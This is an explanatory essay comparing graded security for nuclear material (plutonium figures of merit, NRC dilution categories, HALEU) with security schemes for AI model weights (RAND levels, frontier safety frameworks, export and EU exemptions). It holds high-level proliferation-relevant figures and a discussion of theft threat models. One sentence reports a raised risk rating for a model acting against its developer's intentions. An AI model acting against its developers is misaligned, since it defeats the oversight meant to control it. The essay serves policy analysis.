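Much of the gap between these figures and 80% comes from different assumptions about how much heat a bomb-maker could handle. The low figures also tend to assume one type of weapon. *Figure of Merit Analysis of Proliferation Resistant Plutonium and Uranium* re-evaluated some supposedly proliferation-resistant mixtures because the earlier evaluation had considered only heat and a single simple design. It used Bathke's formula, which also includes critical mass, dose rate and, for less advanced states, neutrons.

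Other critics thought that reactor-grade plutonium was a poor weapon material even without denaturing. Pellaud (2002), in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling*, made the case in detail. Pellaud had been in charge of safeguards at the IAEA, which applies the same rules to nearly all plutonium. He wanted inspectors to divide it into three categories, as they already do with uranium of different enrichments, and to pay more attention to fuel that had spent only a short time in a reactor. He rated plutonium by its share of plutonium-240:

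| Grade | Plutonium-240 | Pellaud's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Super-grade | under 3% | best quality |
| Weapons-grade | 3 to 7% | standard material |
| Fuel-grade | 7 to 18% | practically usable |
| Reactor-grade | 18 to 30% | conceivably usable |
| MOX-grade | over 30% | practically unusable |

The laboratories' reference sample of reactor-grade plutonium is about 28% plutonium-240. Pellaud would call it "conceivably usable", but its FOM1 of 2.13 puts it among the preferred materials. Pellaud and the laboratories disagree even more about plutonium from spent MOX fuel, which he considered practically useless and they scored at around 2.

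Past nuclear explosions do not settle the matter. The Department of Energy announced in 1977, and again in 1994, that in 1962 the United States had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. Pellaud replied that the plutonium came from British reactors whose fuel had not been in use long enough to produce what is now called reactor-grade. He put its plutonium-240 content at around 12%, which is fuel-grade on his scale, but until the 1970s "reactor-grade" meant anything above 7%. According to Pellaud, none of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945 is known to have used plutonium with over 18% plutonium-240. That is weak evidence that such plutonium doesn't work, since countries that could make weapons-grade plutonium had little reason to use anything else.

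The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) gives the official American position that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient than others. A group of laboratory experts, the Proliferation Vulnerability Red Team, had already made the same point: "All plutonium is good plutonium; some is better than other." The 1997 paper is an extract from the department's longer study of what to do with surplus plutonium, *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage*. Bathke and colleagues quote the department as excepting only plutonium with more than 80% plutonium-238, and as saying that the difficulties of reactor-grade plutonium would not stop even a developing state or a sub-national group.

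Much of this dispute is about who wants the plutonium. In *The Attractiveness of Materials in Advanced Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, Bathke, Ebbinghaus and colleagues (2009) rated reactor-grade plutonium for each kind of adversary. Its attractiveness to an advanced state or a sub-national group was high if the fuel had been lightly used and medium if it had been heavily used. Its attractiveness was low for an unadvanced state that needs a reliably high yield. The team suspected that people who dismissed reactor-grade plutonium had applied the neutron penalty to every possible weapon, although it matters only for this last group.

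Pellaud defined a weapon as something easy to handle and store, with a predictable effect, and by that standard he ruled out even fuel-grade plutonium. A general planning an arsenal might well agree with him, but a terrorist group would have no such requirements.

However, choosing an adversary resolves only part of the disagreement. Pellaud also doubted that a sub-national group could master the technology without help from the state it was operating in, while the department thought that such a group could build a device with a significant yield. What a small group can do is a factual question, and the evidence is mostly secret. Pellaud quoted Robert Dautray, a leading figure in the French weapons programme, who complained that he knew of no unclassified reference that rigorously supported the official view and that expert reports just cited one another.

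The laboratories' approach seems safer for deciding how to guard a store of plutonium, because overrating the material wastes money on guards, while underrating it could let a terrorist group obtain a bomb. The approach is less helpful for comparing two reactor designs, because FOM1 does not count obstacles that would affect only some adversaries.

### What a single score leaves out

Some of the strongest criticism of the figure of merit came from inside Livermore. King, Bradley and colleagues argued in *The application of a figure of merit for nuclear explosive utility* (2009, published in a journal in 2010) that one score is not enough to judge how attractive a material is to a thief. FOM1 covers the last stage of the plot, after the thief has taken the material, moved it and extracted the metal, and many thieves would fail before that stage.

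Their example was LIFE, a power plant that Livermore was designing, in which laser-driven fusion would help burn fission fuel. They compared it with an ordinary reactor running on MOX made from weapons-grade plutonium. LIFE's fuel would start with 6,840 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, spread over 13.2 million pebbles, each two centimetres across and containing about half a gram. A thief would need more than 15,000 fresh pebbles to collect 8 kilograms of plutonium, which the IAEA defines as one significant quantity.

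The plutonium in the pebbles starts with a score of about 2.6, which drops below 2 after four and a half years in the plant and eventually below 1.5. It never drops below 1, so on FOM1 alone the plutonium remains usable throughout. The amount of plutonium also falls. After 5.75 years, a thief would need around 20 tonnes of pebbles to get one significant quantity (which King and colleagues adjusted for the changing mix of isotopes), and after 6.9 years the entire plant would contain less than one significant quantity. When the ordinary reactor needed refuelling, its fuel would still contain about 300 significant quantities, with a score above 2. The two plants' scores differ by about a point at most, which barely reflects how much they differ as targets.

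King and colleagues wanted a full measure of attractiveness to include at least five things:

- how hard the material is to handle during the theft
- how hard it is to handle in transit
- how hard it is to convert into usable metal
- its figure of merit
- how many significant quantities are there to steal

They suggested calling FOM "nuclear explosives utility" and reserving "attractiveness" for the whole list. They wrote that nobody had yet published a way to put numbers on the other items and combine them.

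As a first step, they proposed multiplying the score by a factor that depends on quantity. In their example, the factor rises from close to 0 for small amounts to close to 1 for large ones. It is about 0.02 at half a significant quantity, 0.5 at one, and about 0.98 at one and a half.

Under this method, 4 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would score 2.73 × 0.02, or roughly 0.06, and count as unattractive, even though Bathke considers that amount enough for a device. Negative scores would also put materials in the wrong order. Multiplying −2 by 0.02 gives −0.04, so a small amount of a very unattractive material would rank above a large amount of it. King and colleagues said that the details still needed work and that other analysts might set the factor differently. But the problem with negative scores would remain whatever factor they chose, because zero on a logarithmic scale does not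 mean "no attractiveness".

The original team, Bathke and colleagues, largely agreed with the broader point. In 2010 they called the score "a small but important part" of the overall risk and said it overlapped with only one of six measures in an international method for assessing proliferation resistance. They also described two ways to adapt the formula to a thief with fewer resources.

One is to use the radiation from the whole stolen item. If the thief has no shielded facility, D becomes the dose rate of the complete fuel assembly and N its full weight. Suppose an assembly weighs 181 kilograms, like those for the Indian reactor, and gives off 500 rads per hour. The radiation term alone is 18.1 and the score is about −0.26, whatever the quality of the plutonium inside.

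The other is to score the unpurified alloy that such a thief could make. For the Indian reactor's thorium fuel, this alloy has no critical mass under ordinary conditions, so its score is minus infinity. The uranium-233 separated from the same fuel scores 2.55. The same item can therefore score at either end of the scale, depending on whether the thief can purify the material.

A score based on the whole assembly also changes with age, because the assembly's radiation fades. Todosow and colleagues considered an adversary who steals one of the Indian assemblies and can reprocess it. They calculated that the assembly's score would rise above 1 about 38 years after it left the reactor.

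## Can low attractiveness justify lighter protection?

The weapons laboratories found no fuel cycle that would justify weaker protection. But a main purpose of grading material is to allow lighter protection for the less useful kinds, and the Department of Energy has done this since 1980. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial plants, have wanted to do something similar since at least 2008.

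### Grading by isotope and quantity

The table in the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* comes from the IAEA's 2011 recommendations on physical protection. It has three categories for fresh material:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
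| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | – | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | – | – | 10 kg or more |

The NRC's table sets the category by isotope and quantity, whether the material is a metal ingot or a weak solution. Six kilograms of plutonium in a weak solution is Category I in this table but Category III in the Department of Energy's. The NRC's table is also stricter for uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 in 19% enriched uranium is Category II for the NRC and the IAEA but Category IV for the department. Taking attractiveness into account can therefore lower protection considerably, depending on where the grader sets the boundaries between levels.

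### The case for counting form and dilution

In *Material Categorization and Future Fuel Cycle Facility Security-Related Rulemaking* (2009), Borchardt, the NRC's executive director, set out the staff's case for adding attractiveness to the table and asked the commissioners for permission to do so. In one example, 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was Category I whether it was in metal form or scattered through a railcar of contaminated soil.

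The NRC avoided making anyone guard soil like bomb material by granting exemptions, for instance to waste disposal sites that held a Category I quantity at very low concentration. Borchardt thought the NRC could manage exemptions for the existing plants, but not if many new kinds of plant applied. Exemptions took up staff time, and inconsistent ones might already have made the rules less effective. The public often couldn't see the reasoning behind them because the decisions involved sensitive or classified information.

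Mixed-oxide fuel (MOX) was the most pressing case. A finished assembly weighs 500 to 600 kilograms, which makes it hard to steal, but it contains enough plutonium to be Category I. No commercial carrier in the United States could transport Category I material, so the Department of Energy's secure convoys would have to move it. When the Catawba power station tested a few French-made assemblies, the NRC set requirements stricter than those for an ordinary power plant but lighter than those for Category I.

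The industry wanted the change too. The Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, asked for graded rules by 2012, and companies told the staff that a reprocessing plant might not be economically viable with full Category I security.

The technical case may still be right, and the soil example is hard to argue with. But Borchardt also wrote that the existing levels were conservative enough for every form of material, so for most licensees the new table would either leave requirements unchanged or reduce them. The main exceptions involved americium and neptunium, which can also be used in a nuclear explosive but aren't in the existing table. The staff wanted large quantities of them protected similarly to highly enriched uranium.

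### The dilution factor

The commissioners approved a revised scheme in 2010 but left reprocessing for a separate, lower-priority rule. The staff published a draft of the technical case in June 2014. It drew 26 comment submissions, according to the NRC's *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*. The staff completed the final version, called a regulatory basis, in January 2015.

Its main addition was a number called the dilution factor, which Reed (2022), in *Enhanced Security for Special Nuclear Material*, later summarised for reactor operators. For solids it is:

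dilution factor = weight of uranium-235, uranium-233 and plutonium ÷ total weight of the material

The total includes everything a thief could not remove by simple mechanical means. A steel can or a fuel rod's cladding doesn't count, but uranium oxide blended with plutonium oxide does.

Solid material was "moderately dilute" if the factor was at least 1% but below an upper limit of 10% for plutonium or uranium-233 and 20% for uranium-235. For solutions, the range was 1 to 25 grams per litre, the same as in the Department of Energy's level D. Solids below 1% were "highly dilute". Reed's example was processing waste containing too little enriched uranium to be worth recovering.

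Take 100 kilograms of mixed-oxide powder containing 5 kilograms of plutonium. It holds two and a half times the Category I quantity, but its dilution factor is 5%, so it would be moderately dilute. The staff proposed to protect such material like Category II. Horowitz, whose 2025 paper for Sandia National Laboratories compares the two sets of proposed duties, lists these differences among others:

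| | Category I | Moderately dilute Category I |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent anyone from removing the material | Detect an attempt immediately and delay the thief until police can recover the material |
| Armed staff | At least ten tactical responders, plus armed officers | Armed guards, with no minimum number |
| Alarm stations | Two on site, both bullet-resistant | One bullet-resistant station on site; the second can be elsewhere |
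| Insiders | Risk analysis, behavioural observation, two-person rule | Access authorisation |

The change of aim matters more than the number of guards. A site that has to prevent removal needs enough force of its own to stop the attack, while one that only has to detect and delay relies on the local police to arrive in time, with enough people and weapons to take the material back.

Dilution makes lighter protection easier to justify because the thief has more weight to carry and must then process the material chemically before the plutonium is usable. How much the weight helps depends on where in the class the material falls. Two kilograms of plutonium comes in 200 kilograms of material at a dilution factor of 1%, but in only about 20 kilograms at just under 10%. For 5 kilograms of uranium-235, the load falls from 500 kilograms at 1% to about 25 at just under 20%. One person could carry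 either of the smaller loads, so at that end of the range nearly all the extra protection comes from the chemical processing, which starts only after the thief has got away.

### What became of the rule

In April 2016 the commissioners told the staff to suspend the work, according to the NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2023). They also asked for a working group with the Department of Energy, and the group delivered a classified report in August 2017. A year later the commissioners restarted the rulemaking, but they left out attractiveness and limited it to turning the security orders issued after the September 2001 attacks into general regulations.

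In October 2019 the staff recommended dropping even the narrower version. The commissioners refused, and in August 2021 they told the staff to come back with a full range of options (Vietti-Cook, 2021, *Staff Requirements*). One option Reed presented in 2022 was to resume the 2015 rulemaking. The staff's paper to the commissioners was due in November 2023.

The attractiveness scheme stalled in 2016 and fell outside the rule's scope in 2018. Horowitz reported in September 2025 that the NRC had never finalised the rule. This rulemaking, on material security, is easily confused with one on licensing reprocessing plants, which the NRC terminated in 2021 because companies showed little near-term interest in building any. The commissioners declined to end the material security rulemaking that same year.

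### Sandia's proposal for reprocessing plants

By 2025 there was some interest again. Horowitz expected that companies developing new reactors might want to reprocess fuel on the same site, which would mean holding Category I quantities of plutonium. The NRC still had no rules designed for this, and Horowitz proposed starting from the unfinished 2015 scheme. A plant whose product stayed below 10% plutonium and 20% uranium-235 by weight might then have a case for the lighter duties.

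Such a plant would probably need to dilute its product, because the product would not be radioactive enough to qualify for lighter protection on that ground. At a site with both diluted and undiluted material, the site's own armed force could protect a vault of undiluted material. The police could respond to thefts from a separate store of diluted material, as long as its walls and locks could delay a thief until they arrived. The operator would have to demonstrate this with scenario analysis and train with the police at least once a year. Horowitz left open the large question of how these theft rules would fit with rules against sabotage.

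A uranium-plutonium product with less than 10% plutonium would score below 1 on the weapons laboratories' figure of merit, which gives the proposal some support. But the low score applies only if a thief can't separate the two elements.

The 2015 scheme would also remove the insider risk analysis and the two-person rule for a moderately dilute store. This is a weakness because a reprocessing plant contains the equipment for separating plutonium, so how dilute the product is depends partly on how the staff run the plant. It would be reasonable to keep both measures even if the number of guards were reduced.

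### High-assay low-enriched uranium

Many of the experimental small reactors now seeking American licences need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which in the range relevant here is enriched to between 10% and 20%. The NRC's table never places this material above Category II, so a company with 10 tonnes of uranium-235 in this form would be in the same category as one with 10 kilograms.

The physical case for protecting uranium enriched to just under 20% more lightly than highly enriched uranium is mostly that a critical mass takes much more of it. A bare critical mass is 772 kilograms at 20% enrichment, compared with 52 kilograms at 93%. Category II starts at 10 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 51 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75%, which is around a fifteenth of the bare critical mass. On that view, the table already leaves a wide margin, because a thief would have to steal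 most of a tonne.

In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, published in *Science* in 2024, Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel argued that a bomb-maker could use HALEU without enriching it further, and that an enrichment limit of 10% to 12% would be much safer than 20%. The bare critical mass overstates how much uranium a bomb-maker needs, because surrounding the uranium with a neutron reflector reduces the amount. A limit based on how hard the uranium is to carry also does little to stop a state from diverting it from its own reactors.

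Bathke's 2021 warning about large-scale use of fuel enriched beyond 5% is instead based on a comparison with the fuel most reactors use today. Much of the disagreement depends on this choice of comparison, since HALEU looks unattractive compared with weapons-grade uranium but worrying compared with the fuel it would replace. Bathke's comparison seems the right one for deciding whether to build a new fleet of reactors, because the alternative to HALEU is ordinary fuel, not weapons-grade uranium.

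A single percentage limit also misses a difference between HALEU and Sandia's diluted plutonium. A thief can separate the plutonium with chemistry but can't use it as it is. Improving HALEU takes an enrichment plant, which a small group won't have, but if Kemp and the others are right, a large enough amount is already usable. Taken literally, the 2015 definition would also have rated all HALEU no higher than moderately dilute, even as pure metal, because uranium enriched to less than 20% can't be more than 20% uranium-235 by weight.

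The NRC has since moved towards more protection for HALEU. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would rewrite the 1979 theft requirements for Category II. After 2001 the agency ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material, but not for Category II. At the time, only research reactors and similar facilities held Category II material, and the agency dealt with those by letter. A company opening a HALEU fuel plant would therefore have faced the most outdated rules of the three categories.

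Under the proposal, a Category II site would have to detect a theft promptly, keep the material in a controlled area, delay anyone trying to take it in bulk and analyse its own weak points. The NRC says this would let sites choose protection "commensurate to the attractiveness of the material". The commissioners could also add or remove measures for a particular site. Existing licensees would not have to change anything, because the agency already considers their approved plans good enough.

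Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), responded in the organisation's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). UCS called the HALEU provision a "bright spot" and took it as recognition that the fuel is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. It criticised most of the other changes, especially one that would let power plants rely entirely on the police for their armed response. The package would also delete the special rules for MOX at power reactors, which the NRC adopted after the Catawba test and has never applied to anyone. The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years.

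The proposal would keep HALEU in Category II but raise the protection required for that category. Under a limit of 10% to 12%, much HALEU would instead count as weapon material.

### When a ranking becomes an argument for relaxing

The Department of Energy began grading material because it couldn't guard everything equally well. It pays for the guards at both the weapon-part vault and the scrap store, so money saved on scrap can go to the vault. But when a commercial licensee gets lighter rules for its diluted plutonium, the company keeps the savings and no vault elsewhere becomes safer. The ranking may be just as accurate in both cases, but under commercial licensing the public takes on some extra risk in return for cheaper fuel or a new plant. That could be a good trade, though it needs a different justification from the one the department had in 1980.

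A ranking can also help avoid stricter rules that new evidence would otherwise require. In an example from the 2009 paper, some research reactors are exempt from Category I rules because their fuel is so radioactive. Borchardt noted that if the NRC raised the outdated radiation threshold, grading by attractiveness might spare these reactors the extra security.

Borchardt's staff expected that licensees would keep material in less attractive forms to save on security, and counted this as a benefit. A plant's designers could dilute its plutonium throughout the process and accept a bigger building in return for fewer guards. If they diluted the plutonium to 2%, a thief would have to carry 100 kilograms of material to get 2 kilograms of plutonium, which is a real obstacle.

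But the rule would allow the same lighter protection at 9.9% as at 2%. A thief needs 20.2 kilograms of material at 9.9% and 19.8 kilograms at 10.1%. For a difference of 400 grams, the site could wait for the police instead of having to stop the theft itself. Further dilution leaves more material to process and store, so an operator has a reason to stop just below the limit. Similarly, the export version of India's thorium reactor was designed for uranium enriched to 19.75%, just under the 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium.

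More grades would make each jump smaller but the table more complicated. Regulators could also keep prevention as the aim for any Category I quantity, and let dilution reduce only the number of guards and barriers needed to achieve it. Or they could leave the decision to an official who looks at each site, as the Department of Energy now does and the NRC's 2026 proposal would partly allow. An official can recognize that a 9.9% product is nearly identical to a 10% product. But case-by-case decisions bring back the problem the NRC's staff complained about in 2009, when security depended on individual exemptions that outsiders often could not check.

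## Do AI security schemes already rank weights by attractiveness?

AI security schemes rank weights by attractiveness only in part. The Department of Energy grades nuclear material first, then decides how closely to protect it. The best-known scale for AI models covers only the protection step. Several developers also list dangerous capabilities that call for more security, and two sets of government rules have exempted models weaker than a freely available one. None of these schemes grades weights by how useful they would be to a thief.

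### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the security a developer would need to stop one of five kinds of attack, which RAND ranked by the attacker's resources and skill.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
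| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

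To decide what each level should require, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. The experts then helped score each method from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. The score was a rough estimate of how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security.

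RAND assigns a defence to the lowest level whose attackers have a realistic chance (any score above 1) of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weaker kinds of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a developer can mostly ignore those eight until it aims for SL4. The experts agreed much more about criminals and amateurs than about states, so the requirements for the top two levels are less certain.

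A developer's security level therefore describes its defences. A developer could keep a five-year-old chatbot at SL4 and its newest model at SL1, so the levels don't show which model is worth stealing.

The value of the weights does affect the scores in one place. RAND counted a method as feasible only if the attacker would be willing to use it, given the cost and the risk of getting caught. That willingness depends on what there is to steal, and RAND was considering frontier models. An intelligence service might spend two years getting an agent hired in order to copy a frontier model, but probably not to copy one that is three generations old. The levels are therefore designed for a very attractive target, and may be stricter than an ordinary one needs.

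RAND mostly did not specify which models need which security level. It excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure, and gave danger to public safety as one reason weights might be critical. It called the assessment of large-scale risks from models a "nascent field", and suggested that security measures might one day depend on each model's assessed risk. The measures could apply by default to a potentially risky model until someone had assessed it.

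That default is the opposite of the Department of Energy's, whose level E covers any material that doesn't fit a higher level. The difference seems reasonable, because a laboratory can measure how much uranium-235 is in a drum, while developers often discover what a model can do only after months of testing and use.

RAND expected others to supply the missing grades for model weights. It said it needed a scale of attackers because developers and policymakers were trying to match models' capabilities to security requirements.

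### Capabilities that call for more security

Google DeepMind has come closest to ranking weights by attractiveness. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists capabilities that could make a model dangerous and recommends a RAND security level for each. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 does so for its most serious thresholds. The table simplifies both.

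| What the model can do | Google DeepMind | Anthropic, for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons | about SL2 | precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | no separate threshold | about SL4 |
| Give serious help with major cyberattacks | about SL2 | no threshold |
| Greatly speed up AI research | about SL3 | about SL4, if progress doubles |
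| Replace AI researchers | about SL4 | about SL4 |

This looks a lot like a graded table for weights, with capability in place of chemical form. Both companies recommend about SL4, the highest level in the table, for models that could replace AI researchers. Anthropic argues that faster AI research could make all the other threats "develop very quickly". A thief could use such a model to build better ones, whereas stolen plutonium can't make more plutonium on its own.

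The required level of security also depends on who might steal the weights. Anthropic would set it by the strongest plausible attacker not bound by a credible safety regime, and developers within such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats. The same model could therefore need less protection if its developer's main rivals joined an enforceable agreement.

But a company whose models cross one of these thresholds doesn't have to reach the security level paired with it. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and SL4 appears only in the recommendations. For models that could replace experts in developing new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" standard. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects, which may or may not produce SL4. Google DeepMind also recommends its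 levels for the whole field, because it argues that one company's security is worth much less if its competitors don't match it.

Anthropic used to tie security more closely to capability. An earlier version of its policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard, aimed at thieves who don't work for a state, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company dropped this structure in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the change, gives as one reason that a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. The Department of Energy's 2026 order made a similar change, keeping the table of grades but loosening the requirements attached to them.

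The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High in any field needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High security standard. OpenAI had not yet defined a Critical security standard, and committed to halting further development of any model that reached Critical until it had. The scheme is coarser than Google DeepMind's because it requires the same standard of security for a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen as for one that works like a mid-career research engineer.

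#### What the thresholds leave out

All three frameworks base their thresholds on how much harm a model could do, which in nuclear terms is closer to consequence than to attractiveness. A model that could run a profitable trading desk or design a better chip might be extremely attractive to a thief, but it would reach none of these thresholds unless it also had one of the listed capabilities. The frameworks may not need to cover commercial value, since it gives a company its own reason to guard the weights, but a ranking by attractiveness would have to include it.

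The frameworks also omit most other properties that might make weights attractive. Two models with the same skill at biology get the same grade even if one runs on a single server and the other needs a data centre. A weapons laboratory would want to know about that difference before comparing how useful the two models would be to a small group.

The companies also disagree about which capabilities count. Google DeepMind and OpenAI include hacking, but Anthropic has no threshold for it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that hacking nevertheless drove many of the changes in Anthropic's latest risk assessment, including a higher rating for the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also held back Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

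Mythos 5 shows why a grade should apply to the weights, not the product. Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, has the same weights but broader classifiers, which are separate systems that block dangerous requests. The classifiers make Fable 5 the safer product for ordinary customers, but a thief who copied either model's weights would get the same file, without the classifiers.

#### A fixed or a moving starting point

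Measuring how much a model helps requires a baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests using a world with nothing better than the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. When the baseline date is fixed, a model that crosses the threshold stays above it, however good the free alternatives become.

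However, Anthropic also asks developers to argue that theft of the weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. If an open-weight model already offered the same help, a developer could argue that stealing a closed one would add little risk. A developer could therefore plausibly argue for light protection even for a model over the capability threshold. The policy doesn't specify how much this argument could reduce the required protection, and a developer that wanted to save money on security would have a strong incentive to use it.

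### Models that a free one already matches

Some governments have written that argument into their rules. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a set of export controls mostly on AI chips but also on weights. A new export classification, ECCN 4E091, applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send those weights to much of the world.

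The department left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open-weight one, even if training the closed model took more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

The European Union has a similar exemption in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Signatories commit to protecting these models against theft and unauthorised release. They must also specify which attackers their security should stop, taking into account their models' current and expected capabilities.

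A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. For other models, the commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

These exemptions resemble the Department of Energy's level E, because in both cases the asset's usefulness limits the protection it needs. Uranium enriched to less than 20% stays in Category IV no matter how much of it a site holds. Similarly, the code does not require a company that spent $300 million training a model to guard its weights if a better model is free.

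RAND saw no value in guarding copies of a public model. The American and European exemptions went further and also covered different models that were weaker than a public one. Someone who only wants to run the best model they can get would gain nothing by stealing either, but a competitor might still want the weaker model to learn how its developer built it.

Level E material also keeps some protection because the department still has to account for it, whereas the code's security commitment doesn't apply to an exempt model.

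Nuclear material and model weights differ most in what can change their grade. Uranium enriched to 19% stays at 19% whatever anyone else does. Irradiated fuel becomes more attractive over decades as its radiation fades. Weights usually become less attractive, and much faster. If a laboratory in another country releases a stronger open-weight model, a closed model can become exempt that day, even though its own weights haven't changed. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its capability gap with the United States.

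A moving line lets developers stop guarding old models when there is no longer any benefit. But someone has to keep comparing models, and "inferior" is hard to apply to a system with many abilities. Suppose a closed model is worse than the best open one at mathematics, programming and translation but better at designing proteins. On a strict reading of the European code, it isn't inferior and needs protection, but a developer that compared average benchmark scores might conclude that it was exempt. The strict reading is safer, because a thief might want the model only for designing proteins.

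The 10^26 threshold raises a different problem, because it measures the number of operations used to train a model instead of what the model can do. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be to grade uranium by the work spent on enriching it. That would be fairly accurate for uranium, because the physics ties the work closely to the result. The link is looser for AI, because better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and distillation can transfer some of a stronger model's ability with relatively little computation. The American rule partly corrected for this by exempting weaker models, but it had no way to add capable models below the threshold, so a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have escaped the control.

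### How well developers protect their weights

The leading developers appear well short of SL4. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3.

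Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Many of the defences that separate SL2 from SL3 are invisible from outside, so the exact rating could as easily be too high as too low.

It matters much less for the main conclusion, which Anthropic had already published. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released on 14 August, assesses the company's own weight security. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that higher bar. Since Anthropic does not claim to stop such attackers, it cannot be at SL4.

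The exclusion of insiders may also help explain a rating just below RAND's SL3, which is supposed to cover them. Anthropic (2026) writes in its policy history that it widened this exclusion in May 2025. Before then, the ASL-3 standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but the revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the ratings apply to the companies, not their models. A single rating can hide large differences inside a company, which might keep its newest weights on an isolated cluster and older ones with several cloud providers. Anthropic does set one capability threshold. According to Faisal, its statement about inadequate security concerned models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released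 in May 2025. That groups together models from more than a year of rapid progress. Similarly, American nuclear sites before 1980 typically applied the same controls to scrap and finished metal.

ai.rud.is lists several controls from the report, including limits on how much data can leave the network, two-person approval for access to weights, and hardware security keys. The data limit is a form of protection, but it relies on the weights' large size, which is a factor in their attractiveness.

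Anthropic also expects theft to become more tempting, partly because of its own precautions. It is checking its customers more carefully, keeping more records of what they do and making its models harder to distil. Each measure makes it more difficult to get unrestricted use of a model in other ways, so stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. By contrast, nuclear graders can usually assess attractiveness separately from protection, because a lock on one store doesn't make the plutonium in another more useful.

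New capabilities can do the same. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A foreign intelligence service would want a model that can make such discoveries, and SL3 does not stop attackers of that kind. The discoveries would be easier to steal than the model, because a written account of one might be short enough to email.

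In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Rosen says better security would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and reducing employees' access. Those measures could slow the development of new models. This is the strongest practical reason for a ranking, because if a company can work under such conditions for only one or two models, it has to know which ones to choose.

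Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), sets out what a requirement might look like. It draws general lessons about authority, inspection and penalties from seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including one from the nuclear industry. One of its principles, which also underlies graded safeguards, is that requirements should be proportionate to an organisation's level of risk and its ability to meet them.

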